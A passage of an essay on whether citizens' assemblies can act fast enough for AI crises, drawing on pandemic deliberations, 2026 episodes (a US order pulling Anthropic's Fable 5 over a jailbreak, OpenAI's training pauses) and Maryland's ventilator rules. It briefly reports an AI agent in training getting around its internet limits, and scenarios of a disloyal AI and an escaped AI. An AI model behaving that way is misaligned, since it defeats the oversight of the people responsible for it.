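Toronto's planning review panel comes closer to what an emergency would require. The same 28 residents served from 2015 to 2017 and advised the city's planners on whatever questions came up. They trained for four days before they started, so nobody had to explain the basics of city planning each time. But they held only 11 full-day meetings in two years, about one every nine or ten weeks. Unless the city called an extra session, an urgent question would have waited about five weeks on average for the next meeting.

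The evidence that standing assemblies are fast is weak, but the cost savings are easier to believe. DemocracyNext says that making assemblies a regular part of government makes each one easier and less expensive to organise, partly because the authority can build up its own independent secretariat. Lower cost doesn't necessarily mean a faster start, though, since a city could run very cheap assemblies that each take six months.

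A standing assembly would also need new briefing materials for each question. Almost all of the OECD cases with data on preparation time spent at least five weeks preparing, and having members in place removes only some of that work. Training members would be particularly difficult on AI, because a two-year-old briefing on its capabilities would be badly out of date, whereas what Toronto's members learned about planning in 2015 was probably still useful in 2017.

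A much faster version might take two weeks. Staff would spend a week updating the briefing while members arranged time off work. The members would then meet for four consecutive days, and officials would reply within three more. Each step seems feasible, but the records from Toronto, Ostbelgien and Brussels contain no similar case. A government that wanted to rely on such an assembly in a crisis should therefore rehearse it first.

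### The Lockdown Debate

In spring 2020, four organisations tried to run a public deliberation quickly enough to keep up with an emergency. The UK had gone into lockdown in March, and the government was planning a phone app to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worked with the research company Traverse, the participation charity Involve and Bang the Table, which makes consultation software. The central question of their project, the Lockdown Debate, was when people would consider technologies like the app appropriate.

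Traverse and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (2020) explains that they were paying for the project themselves, so instead of running a full lottery they advertised through mutual aid and community groups in Camden, London, and in Kent, and offered each participant £120. Fifty-four people showed interest. The organisers invited 31 of them, choosing for variety, and 29 accepted. One dropped out after the second week, leaving 28. The group was broadly representative of the population, but it had somewhat too many women and too few of the youngest and oldest people, and everyone in it was already online.

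The participants spent about ten hours on the project over three weeks, roughly the time two Saturday meetings would have taken. Each week they had a 90-minute video session in which one or two specialists spoke for ten minutes and then answered questions. They also spent a total of 4.5 hours in small groups and about an hour and a half on activities on their own. The organisers went from the idea to findings in ten weeks, compared with the OECD's usual six or seven months.

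Of the 19 participants who gave feedback, 18 agreed that the information was clear and easy to understand. Fifteen of the 16 who answered a question about time said they'd had enough time to contribute their views, although some wanted longer discussions because they were only just getting into the subject when the hour ended. The organisers were pleased with the conversations but would extend the small-group sessions to 90 minutes if they repeated the exercise.

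The result that worried them was about learning. They asked participants at the start and the end how well informed they felt about the app, and 24 people answered each time:

| How well informed | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Very well | 2 | 4 |
| Quite well | 6 | 4 |
| Not sure | 7 | 3 |
| Quite poorly | 8 | 10 |
| Very poorly | 1 | 3 |

The number who felt poorly informed rose from 9 to 13, although people usually leave a deliberative process feeling better informed. The organisers thought working online might have contributed, since a facilitator on a video call can easily miss that someone looks puzzled. But they put more weight on the subject itself, because the more participants learned, the more they realised that nobody could answer their questions. For instance, the government was trialling the app on the Isle of Wight during the project and had not published the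 results.

The organisers' explanation is plausible. The number of people who felt well informed stayed at eight, so the overall change came from fewer people being unsure and more saying they were poorly informed. Some of them may have learned how little they knew. With only 24 answers each time, a few people changing their minds for unrelated reasons could also have produced much of the difference.

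Missing information limited what the group could produce. The organisers decided not to ask for recommendations, partly because no government department had commissioned the work and partly because too little evidence was public for participants to weigh the trade-offs. The group instead identified the values that should guide such technologies and the questions the government should answer. More meetings wouldn't have done much to make up for the missing evidence unless the government had published its data in the meantime.

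Working with the government might have given the participants access to that data. But the organisers point out that their independence let them be completely open about the process, which they couldn't have been if they had relied on confidential information. Citizens deliberating about an AI company's unreleased model would face the same choice. They could work in public with little evidence, or see more evidence but be unable to tell anybody what had persuaded them.

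Whether the Lockdown Debate finished in time depends on the decision in question. The discussions ended before the government had decided whether to go ahead with the app. In June the government replaced its original design with one that relied on technology from Google and Apple. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020), which presented the participants' conclusions, appeared in August, too late for the choice of design but just as the government was starting a pilot of the new version.

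The participants' conclusions were still relevant because most of them didn't depend on the app's design. They wanted the government to publish evidence that the app worked, let independent reviewers assess it, set clear limits on the use of data, and protect vulnerable people. If they had spent three weeks choosing between two technical designs, their work might have been obsolete by the time it was published. But the Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't show that the government changed anything in response, so the project is better evidence that people can deliberate during a crisis than that people in power will act on their conclusions.

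### The pandemic juries that followed

In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute again allowed ten hours for deliberation, this time for two citizens' juries on the use of data in health emergencies. According to the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute that worked on the project, each jury had 25 members who deliberated online, and both produced recommendations and presented them to experts in the field. So ten hours can be enough for a group to agree on advice. These jurors had some advantages over the people in the Lockdown Debate, because the pandemic was 17 months old and much better understood, and the organisers had asked for recommendations from the start.

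The written report took much longer than the juries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust*, which set out seven principles for handling data in pandemics, came out in July 2022, about a year after the jurors met. This was a research project and nobody was waiting for the answer, but an organiser who promises fast deliberation ought to say when the public can read the results.

Other researchers gave jurors over three times as long. The University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing* describes three juries that each met for 36 hours over eight days to consider data-sharing schemes the government had introduced to deal with the pandemic. At least 87% of jurors were broadly supportive of each scheme, but 77% were very much in support of one used for research, compared with only 38% for the health service's main data store.

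One of these juries deliberated for 36 hours over ten days, so the meetings themselves would fit inside a two-week decision window. Its members held eight online afternoon sessions between 16 and 25 March 2021, according to NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, a health research partnership that led the project with the university. Eighteen people started and 17 finished; one withdrew for personal reasons.

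Yet the Manchester juries came about a year too late to influence the original decisions. *The power and promise of transparency*, a study of their discussions, notes that the government had brought in the data measures under emergency legislation with minimal public consultation. Deliberating faster would have made no difference, because no jury was ready to meet in March 2020 and nobody set these up until after the decisions.

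### How short is too short?

Practitioners mostly agree on a minimum of about four days. Involve treats 30 hours over four days as essential for a citizens' assembly and 45 hours over six days as desirable. DemocracyNext also recommends at least four full days, or about 40 hours, unless the organisers can justify less. It suggests six to ten days for many local questions and says that national assemblies have tended to last 15 to 25 days. The ten-hour events had a third or less of either minimum.

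*How much time do people need for a public deliberation?* (Redman and Carson, 2020) gives the fullest defence of a long process. Redman and Carson both worked for the newDemocracy Foundation, which runs citizens' juries in Australia. They normally want at least five full days of meetings, two weeks or more apart, for a total of nine weeks, and they accept four days as a minimum. They advise governments that can't spare that much time to use another form of consultation.

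They think the gaps are almost as important as the meetings. Between sessions, members read, talk to people they know and wait for answers to their questions. Four one-day meetings on separate weekends leave three gaps in which organisers can find new evidence or invite a speaker members want to hear. Holding the same four days over two full weekends leaves one gap, and holding them consecutively leaves only the nights.

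When a process is shortened, the most serious loss may be members' chance to request evidence. Without time to do so, they have to rely on whatever the organisers chose for them. In an AI crisis, much of that material would probably come from the company or the officials whose conduct is in question. A standing secretariat could reduce the problem by collecting opposing views in advance, but it couldn't predict everything members would want to know.

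Redman and Carson admit that they know of no research comparing shorter and longer processes, and their advice rests on experience. Organisers notice when members complain of being rushed, but they don't see what the same members would have recommended after two days. Perhaps the recommendations would have been much the same.

Deliberative polls suggest that people's views can change in less than four days. In a typical poll, randomly selected people answer a questionnaire, then spend a weekend reading, questioning experts and talking in small groups before answering again. The 14 polls in the OECD's collection lasted 1.6 days on average. But a deliberative poll only has to measure opinions, usually on options that others have written. Participants don't have to reach agreement or draft text, which are often the parts of an assembly that run late.

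In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied when people's views change. They followed a small citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, that was considering the future of a road through rainforest. They measured the jurors' attitudes before the jury began, after the jurors had learned about the issue, and after they had discussed it together. Attitudes changed more during the learning stage than during the discussion.

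If that holds generally, an organiser short of time should cut time from discussion before cutting it from evidence. Members could even do some of the learning at home before they meet. The Lockdown Debate fits this view, since its participants had much more trouble finding out facts than talking to one another. However, the finding comes from a single jury, in which the learning stage came first. People may simply change their minds most when they first think hard about a question, whatever form the thinking takes. Jurors also talk to each other while learning, so the two stages overlap.

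Measuring changes in attitudes also misses part of what discussion does. Members may have settled opinions after the learning stage but still disagree, and they have to find recommendations that most of them can accept. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė mention a common rule of thumb that about 80% of members should be able to live with a recommendation. Reaching that level of agreement takes negotiation, and a group that skips it produces something closer to a poll of its members' individual opinions.

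The four-day minimum therefore seems sensible for an open question such as "How should the government respond to AI systems that can do most office work?", but less convincing for a narrow one. Redman and Carson recommend narrowing the question when time is short, though this makes the deliberation somewhat less thorough. If members only had to decide whether a temporary halt to training a particular model should continue for another month, they would have far less to read and no long list of proposals to write.

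Narrow questions don't always take less time, though. In a citizens' initiative review, about 22 people study a single yes-or-no ballot measure and write a short statement of the key facts for other voters. The OECD's eight examples took 4.4 days on average, slightly longer than the average jury. The days were consecutive, so a review like this could fit into a decision window of a week or two if the members had already been selected.

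Narrowing the question also gives more power to whoever writes it. A government could ask whether to continue a halt for one month or three, without offering the option of ending it. A company could ask which safeguards a model needs before release without asking whether to release it. Redman and Carson advise organisers to explain why they have narrowed a question, so that members don't suspect manipulation. An explanation wouldn't help much if the suspicion were correct, so members would need the right to add an option or refuse the question.

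Speed also affects who can take part. Redman and Carson warn that even a whole-weekend meeting skews recruitment towards people who can spare the time. Four weekdays at short notice would be much harder for a nurse on shifts or a parent without childcare. Pay and a legal right to time off would help, as they do for criminal jurors, but an authority would have to arrange both before the emergency.

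## AI decisions taken within days or weeks, in practice and in exercises

A two-week assembly would be quick compared with any on record. Even so, it would have been far too slow for some of the decisions that people with power over AI have made since 2023, judging by the several cases with known dates.

A date alone can mislead, though, because a sudden event may raise a question that people could have considered earlier. Nobody can predict when a researcher will find a flaw in an AI model, but citizens can help decide months in advance what a company or government should do when someone finds one. Time is too short for public deliberation only if nobody could have been expected to consider the question beforehand.

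Almost any question looks foreseeable afterwards, so a fairer test is whether somebody had written it down, or built a procedure around it, before the event.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision without consulting the staff, and Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only shortly before the public did. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a job and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would return, with a mostly new board.

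The public part of the crisis lasted less than five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that they had been discussing the matter for weeks. Because they had kept it secret, everyone else had only those few days to consider it.

A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about product safety, so the crisis raised a question of authority more than a technical one. Since 2019, OpenAI had had a nonprofit board in charge of a profit-seeking company so that somebody could overrule commercial interests. Anyone who looked at that structure could have asked in advance what would happen if investors and employees refused to accept the board's decision. The directors were able to reverse the dismissal, but most of those who had voted for it lost their seats.

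### The order of 12 June 2026

The fastest government decision on record about an advanced AI model took roughly a day. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first shared it with only 12 partners, who could use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

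Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on Thursday 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up on a call about something else, but *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who says Amazon was responding to a request for feedback.

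By Friday morning the treasury secretary, the White House cyber director and the president's chief of staff were discussing it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company says instead that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

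During that day, officials heard from Amazon and at least five other companies, asked the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings, and spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on three calls. None of the published accounts mentions Congress, a court or anybody speaking for the public.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). So the decision was reversible, but customers went without the models for more than two weeks.

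Amazon's finding was new, and if officials were right about the danger, every hour that Fable stayed online mattered. But the question behind the order was months old. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected. US officials had also helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. When Anthropic released the model, it said openly that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable and that somebody would eventually find a broader one. Officials could therefore have foreseen that they would soon have to decide what to do about a jailbreak.

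Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, made a similar criticism in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He called the safety concerns predictable and said there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He is not a neutral judge of the Trump administration, but the timing is consistent with his criticism. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a call for mandatory independent testing of cybersecurity and other risks came two days before the order.

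An assembly would have been no help with the technical part of the dispute, because even people who had Amazon's report disagreed. Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, thought the government's response was out of proportion to what it contained. White House officials thought they had proof of a threat.

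Even if everybody had agreed that the jailbreak gave attackers a small but real advantage, somebody would still have had to decide whether that justified taking a tool away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people, whether citizens of allied countries should lose it too, how much notice a company deserves, and whether the government must explain itself. These are choices about values, and citizens could have considered all of them in May. There may have been some common ground, because Anthropic accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Instead, the two sides started discussing how to judge the seriousness of future jailbreaks only after the order had taken effect.

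### Thirty days before release

Ten days before the administration acted against Anthropic, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft of the 2 June order had specified 90 days. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

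Companies may have little choice in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June launched it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days. OpenAI had agreed to the restriction two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

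The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this when Trump signed the order, arguing that it would amount to compulsory approval of new models.

Thirty days is too short for an average citizens' jury, but a panel with its members already in place could finish as quickly as the ten-day Manchester jury and leave officials time to respond. Its members might still have very little to discuss if the evidence about the model was secret.

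The better opportunity came while officials were writing the framework, which they reportedly finished in early August, about two months after the order. A standing panel could have spent five weeks of that time discussing what level of risk should delay a release, who should get early access and what the government owes a company it turns down. None of these questions depends on secret details of a particular model.

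The administration, however, didn't publish the framework even after finishing it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued in September to get information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two months would have been long enough to hear from the public, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle to public input here than speed.

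### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Companies can act faster than governments because they control the computers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in new ways that its pre-deployment tests hadn't caught.

A larger interruption followed a security incident that month involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped some research use of its most advanced models. On 7 August, it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of cyber capability in its safety rules. It paused reinforcement learning, training in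 which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

The public mostly learned about OpenAI's two-week pause after the company had decided on it and partly reversed it. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, though the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) had reported earlier, on 10 August, that the company had halted certain internal activities.

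The second pause began on 20 September, after an AI agent in training got around limits on its internet access. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. It told the public on 25 September and ended the pause on 1 October. The public therefore knew about the pause for the last six of the 11 days OpenAI had to decide how and when to resume.

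Neither account mentions an outside body whose agreement OpenAI needed. The August announcement says only that the company intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops.

Deciding to stop an AI system is very different from deciding to restart it. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its systems should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Involving an assembly at that point would make no sense, because a brief halt is easy to undo and waiting for permission would defeat its purpose.

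Restarting takes longer and depends much more on values. Engineers can find out how an agent got around a restriction and whether a repair works, but they can't determine by testing how much remaining risk is acceptable, or how much delay and expense a company should bear to reduce it. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Whether that is too much or too little depends partly on what the public is owed, and citizens could discuss that question at any time.

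OpenAI was working on its own answer during the second pause. On 28 September, eight days after the incident, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. The paper offered only early guidelines, and OpenAI said it was still working on a fuller framework. An assembly couldn't have recruited its members in those eight days, but it might have had time to influence the fuller framework.

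Only part of the question was new to OpenAI. The company had long had rules for dangerous capabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document setting them out dates back to 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. So people had asked at least three years earlier when a company should hold back a dangerous model. The newer part was the risk of training and testing a model before release. The August announcement suggests they hadn't thought hard enough about this, since OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing rules. By September this part was familiar too, because the company had gone through much the same thing a few weeks before. That month, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow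 down*).

### How the cases compare

| Decision | Who decided | Time from warning to action | Who else was involved | How long until it was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023 | Four directors of OpenAI | Weeks, in private | Neither staff nor investors beforehand | Less than five days |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department and White House | About a day | Amazon, other companies, the NSA and Anthropic | 18 days |
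| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Not public | The government | About 12 days |
| Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Immediate for some work | No outside body named | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Alert within 15 minutes | No outside body named | 11 days |

An assembly that started work when the warning came would not have finished before the June order or either of OpenAI's pauses, even in the two-week version. A panel that had met six months earlier could have discussed the main question of values in every case, with the partial exception of the risks of training in August.

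Apart from Altman's dismissal, these were all decisions to stop or delay something. Decisions to go ahead seem to take longer. Anthropic and its outside testers spent thousands of hours over several weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, and OpenAI had planned its largest training run well before putting it on hold. Going ahead can also be much harder to undo, because a company can restore access to a model it has withdrawn but can't take back one whose files strangers have downloaded. This is fairly encouraging for public deliberation, since the decisions that most need care may also take longer to make. Five cases are too few to establish that, and a company racing a competitor might rush a launch as well.

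Officials also chose some of these deadlines themselves. One official gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and the president's staff settled on 30 days for early access after considering 90 days. They may have had good reasons, but they could have chosen differently. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes American policy in this period as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Officials who work that way will set more of these deadlines, because they have to decide everything again for each new model.

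### Decisions in scenarios and exercises

Nobody has had to decide what to do with an AI system far more capable than people, so researchers have tried to imagine or act out such decisions. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its story centers on a decision in October 2027. Researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their most advanced system, which now does most of their research, is not loyal to them. A newspaper obtains a leaked memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must choose between restricting the system and carrying on to stay ahead of China. The scenario has two endings, one for each choice.

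The committee has only weeks, and its members don't have proof. The public learns of the danger from the leak and can take part in the decision only by protesting. In the ending where the committee carries on, the AI eventually kills nearly everybody, which would make this the only irreversible decision discussed so far.

By the test used for the real cases, however, the question is not sudden, because it was published two and a half years before the month in which it is set. A citizens' assembly could consider now how strong the evidence of disloyalty would have to be before a company must stop using such a system, and whether a rival's progress should count as an excuse to keep using it.

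The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario. In such an exercise, around a dozen people spend a few hours playing the leaders of governments and AI companies, and sometimes the AI systems themselves. An organiser announces what has happened, the players negotiate and state what they will do, and the organiser works out the consequences and moves the story forward. The exercises helped shape the scenario, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

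RAND, an American research organisation, has developed a series of exercises set just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Players act as the president's senior national security advisers in a single session. In one exercise they face widespread cyberattacks and don't know at first whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. The response they favoured depended heavily on whom they blamed. Players also wanted things that would have to be in place beforehand, such as reliable ways to talk to other governments and the ability to analyse an AI-driven attack quickly.

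This is a harder case for public deliberation than the June order, because the answer depends so much on the facts. It makes little sense to ask citizens whether to retaliate against China if nobody knows whether China did anything. They could still say in advance how certain the government should be before it retaliates, and how much disruption they would accept, such as a long shutdown of communications networks, to contain an AI system that had escaped control.

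The game Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Teams of players represent countries and technology companies, and decide over several rounds what research to fund and whether to cooperate. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. They report that races between teams tended to be destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Their evidence comes from the facilitators' memories and notes, and they had no comparison group.

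These exercises can't show how long a real decision window would be, because their designers choose the timing. If a RAND player has an hour to advise the president, that limit comes from the session's schedule. In Intelligence Rising, years pass in an afternoon. Players given six months and a citizens' panel would probably make different decisions, and running that version would be a cheap way to learn whether players under pressure pay attention to what a panel has told them.

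Exercises are better evidence about which questions come up. When different groups of players keep arguing about whether to trust a rival's promise, or how much proof they need before shutting a system down, those questions are good candidates for an assembly's agenda. But the players are usually specialists, and they may overlook questions that other people would raise at once, such as who pays when a hospital loses a service it depends on.

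### Decisions that outsiders never see

The real cases are an unrepresentative sample of fast decisions about AI. Outsiders know about the June order because a popular product disappeared overnight, and about OpenAI's pauses because the company chose to describe them. A company that found a similar problem and kept training would have less reason to disclose it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He wants mandatory reporting and more outside scrutiny of how companies use their models internally.

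A selected sample could make quick decisions look either rarer or more common than they are. Companies may make many quick and important choices that nobody hears about, such as letting a new model run most of their research. Or most of their choices may be slow ones, planned over months, that don't make the news because nothing dramatic happens. Public records are not enough to determine whether quick or slow decisions are more common.

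The visible cases were also unusually easy to reverse. Access to the withdrawn models returned, OpenAI resumed training, and Altman got his job back. The objection from speed is mainly about irreversible decisions, and there is still no clear real example of one made about advanced AI within days. These cases do show how people in authority behave when they think they have only hours. In June 2026, officials called the companies and agencies they already dealt with. To have a say, a citizens' panel would have needed to be one of those contacts beforehand, or to have already written something that officials were obliged to follow.

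## Principles agreed in advance and whether they hold in a crisis

Citizens who can't meet during an emergency can still write instructions for it. This reply to the objection from speed has five steps.

1. Organisers pick a kind of decision that officials or companies will probably have to make in a hurry.
2. Citizens deliberate about the values at stake and about what should be off limits.
3. Somebody turns their conclusions into written guidance.
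4. An authority appoints people to apply the guidance and requires them to follow it.
5. Afterwards, somebody reviews what those people did and corrects the guidance.

This is the thinking in advance that Scarry recommends, done by citizens. There is no clear case of anyone completing all five steps for an urgent decision about advanced AI. The closest test comes from medicine. Long before COVID-19, doctors knew that a pandemic could leave them with too few ventilators, the machines that breathe for people who can't.

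### Rationing ventilators in Maryland

Between May 2012 and May 2014, a team led by Johns Hopkins University held 15 half-day forums across Maryland on who should get a ventilator in a severe flu pandemic. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports that 324 people took part, in eight forums for the general public and seven for people who worked in health care or disaster response. The team couldn't afford random selection, so it advertised in newspapers, on the radio and through community groups. Of the lay participants who gave details, 63% had a degree.

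Participants received a background paper beforehand. On the day, they talked in groups of five to nine, then questioned a panel of experts whom the organisers had told to stick to facts. They discussed six principles and, in a survey at the end, said how often doctors should use each one and which should come first.

| Give priority to | Use often or always | Use first |
|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the current illness | 71% | 31% |
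| Those likely to live longest after recovering | 56% | 38% |
| Those of most value to others in a pandemic, such as health workers | 48% | 17% |
| Those who have lived through the fewest stages of life | 30% | 3% |
| Whoever arrives first | 21% | 10% |
| The winners of a lottery | 4% | 1% |

Preferences differed between groups. Long survival came first overall only because the professionals strongly favoured it. Among lay participants, surviving the current illness led by 35% to 29%. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and location, Black participants had about a third of the odds of white participants of wanting to use long survival often or always.

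The hardest question was whether doctors should ever take a patient off a ventilator that is keeping them alive so that somebody else can use it. About half of the 122 people who answered it both before and after the half-day discussion changed their answer. By the end, 63% said yes, although lay participants were less willing than professionals.

Two groups of experts turned the results into recommendations in early 2015, and the written guidance followed in August 2017. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) gives a patient one to four points according to how badly their organs are failing, and three more if they will probably die of another condition within a year. The patient with the fewest points gets the ventilator. Age breaks ties, and chance, preferably a lottery, breaks any that remain.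 So a 52-year-old with two points would get a ventilator ahead of a 24-year-old with three.

This is much more definite than a principle such as "save the most lives". *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, a review of state guidelines during COVID-19, describes broad agreement among doctors, ethicists and states that ventilators should be used to do the greatest good for the greatest number. But people who agree on that can still disagree about whether to count age or chronic illness, and a doctor with two patients and one ventilator needs to know whether to count them.

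The Maryland framework also deliberately left some details open. Each patient would get a minimum trial on the ventilator, and a central committee would set its length once doctors knew how the disease behaved. If survivors typically needed four days, the trial would last at least four. This seems a good way to handle facts nobody can foresee, because the citizens' priorities stay the same while a better-informed committee sets the length.

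But the experts also left out value to others, a principle that nearly half the participants wanted to use often or always. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021), a debrief by people who worked on Maryland's response to COVID-19, explains that bioethicists generally oppose giving front-line workers extra priority for scarce treatment. Participants in the forums had also meant different things by "value", from treating patients now to rebuilding society later. The lottery, the least popular of the six principles, became the preferred final tie-breaker.

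These may have been good decisions, but the experts made them. The writers in step 3 can change what the citizens decided in step 2. Organisers could limit this by bringing some participants back to read the draft and asking the writers to justify each change.

### What happened in 2020

Maryland's framework was meant to take effect only if the governor declared a catastrophic health emergency and ordered hospitals to start rationing. He made the declaration on 5 March 2020. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide for hospitals, *Key Considerations for COVID-19 Emergency Triage Policies in Maryland* (2020), notes that he had not issued the order. The state also had not adopted the framework in the two and a half years since its completion, and Elson and colleagues say they don't know why.

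Starting in March, five health systems with about half of the state's hospitals turned the framework into a working plan, which Ehmann, Zink and colleagues (2020) published as *Operational recommendations for scarce resource allocation in a public health crisis*. The health systems hoped the governor would order every hospital to use it if rationing became necessary. An order would also have legally protected doctors who moved a ventilator from one patient to another. The governor decided to hold the plan back until he needed it.

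Elson and colleagues report that several hospitals never received the draft that the state hospital association circulated in May. At one small hospital, the director of chaplaincy went to great lengths to find out what staff should do if equipment ran out. The five systems asked a state network of ethics committees not to pass on its copy because they feared that hospitals would apply different versions. In August the network asked the governor's office to publish the plan and invite comments, but it had received no reply when its members wrote their account.

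Maryland got through the spring without rationing ventilators, partly because the governor set out to add 6,700 hospital beds. Many forum participants had also looked for ways to get more ventilators before they would discuss who should go without. Because doctors didn't have to ration, nobody knows whether they would have followed the framework under pressure.

Hospitals came closer to using emergency rules during the Omicron wave. The Maryland Hospital Association says 15 hospitals adopted crisis standards of care around January 2022. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center Activates Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) lists changes to staffing, surgery and paperwork, and UM St. Joseph Medical Center (2022) announced much the same. Neither announcement lists ventilator rationing. The two hospital systems had agreed with each other on when to activate these standards,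 so they didn't have to wait for the governor to decide.

Maryland therefore completed the first three steps and failed at the fourth. The forums had finished almost six years before the pandemic, so slow deliberation didn't keep their conclusions from taking effect. Florida had a similar problem. According to the Florida Bioethics Network, the state commissioned rationing guidelines after the 2009 flu pandemic, received them in 2011 and never formally adopted them.

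### Different publics and later objections

An official willing to adopt citizens' principles might still wonder whose to adopt, because different groups have disagreed. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic*, a Canadian study that compares several such exercises, reports that residents at town hall meetings in Minnesota considered almost the same question as the Maryland forums and said life expectancy should not affect who gets a ventilator. In Maryland, a short life expectancy counted three points against a patient, nearly as many as the worst possible score for organ failure. A telephone survey of Canadians gave high priority to the sickest patients, who would come last under Maryland's system.

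Some of this variation probably comes from how organisers worded the questions, and some may reflect real differences between places. Either way, a company with users in dozens of countries shouldn't assume that one panel represents them all.

Principles can also meet objections that nobody raised when they were agreed. Advocates for disabled and older people criticised Maryland's framework once the pandemic made it relevant. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), which two advocacy groups helped write, removed age as a tie-breaker. It also changed the survival criterion from whether a patient would die within a year to whether they would die before leaving hospital.

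Those edits can change who gets a ventilator. One of the 2017 framework's sample cases compares a 45-year-old whose organs are failing badly with a 74-year-old in much better condition who has advanced cancer and will probably die within a year. Each gets four points, and the 45-year-old gets the ventilator because they are younger. Under the 2022 version, the 45-year-old still gets four points. The 74-year-old gets only one, provided they are likely to leave hospital alive, and the lower score gives them the ventilator.

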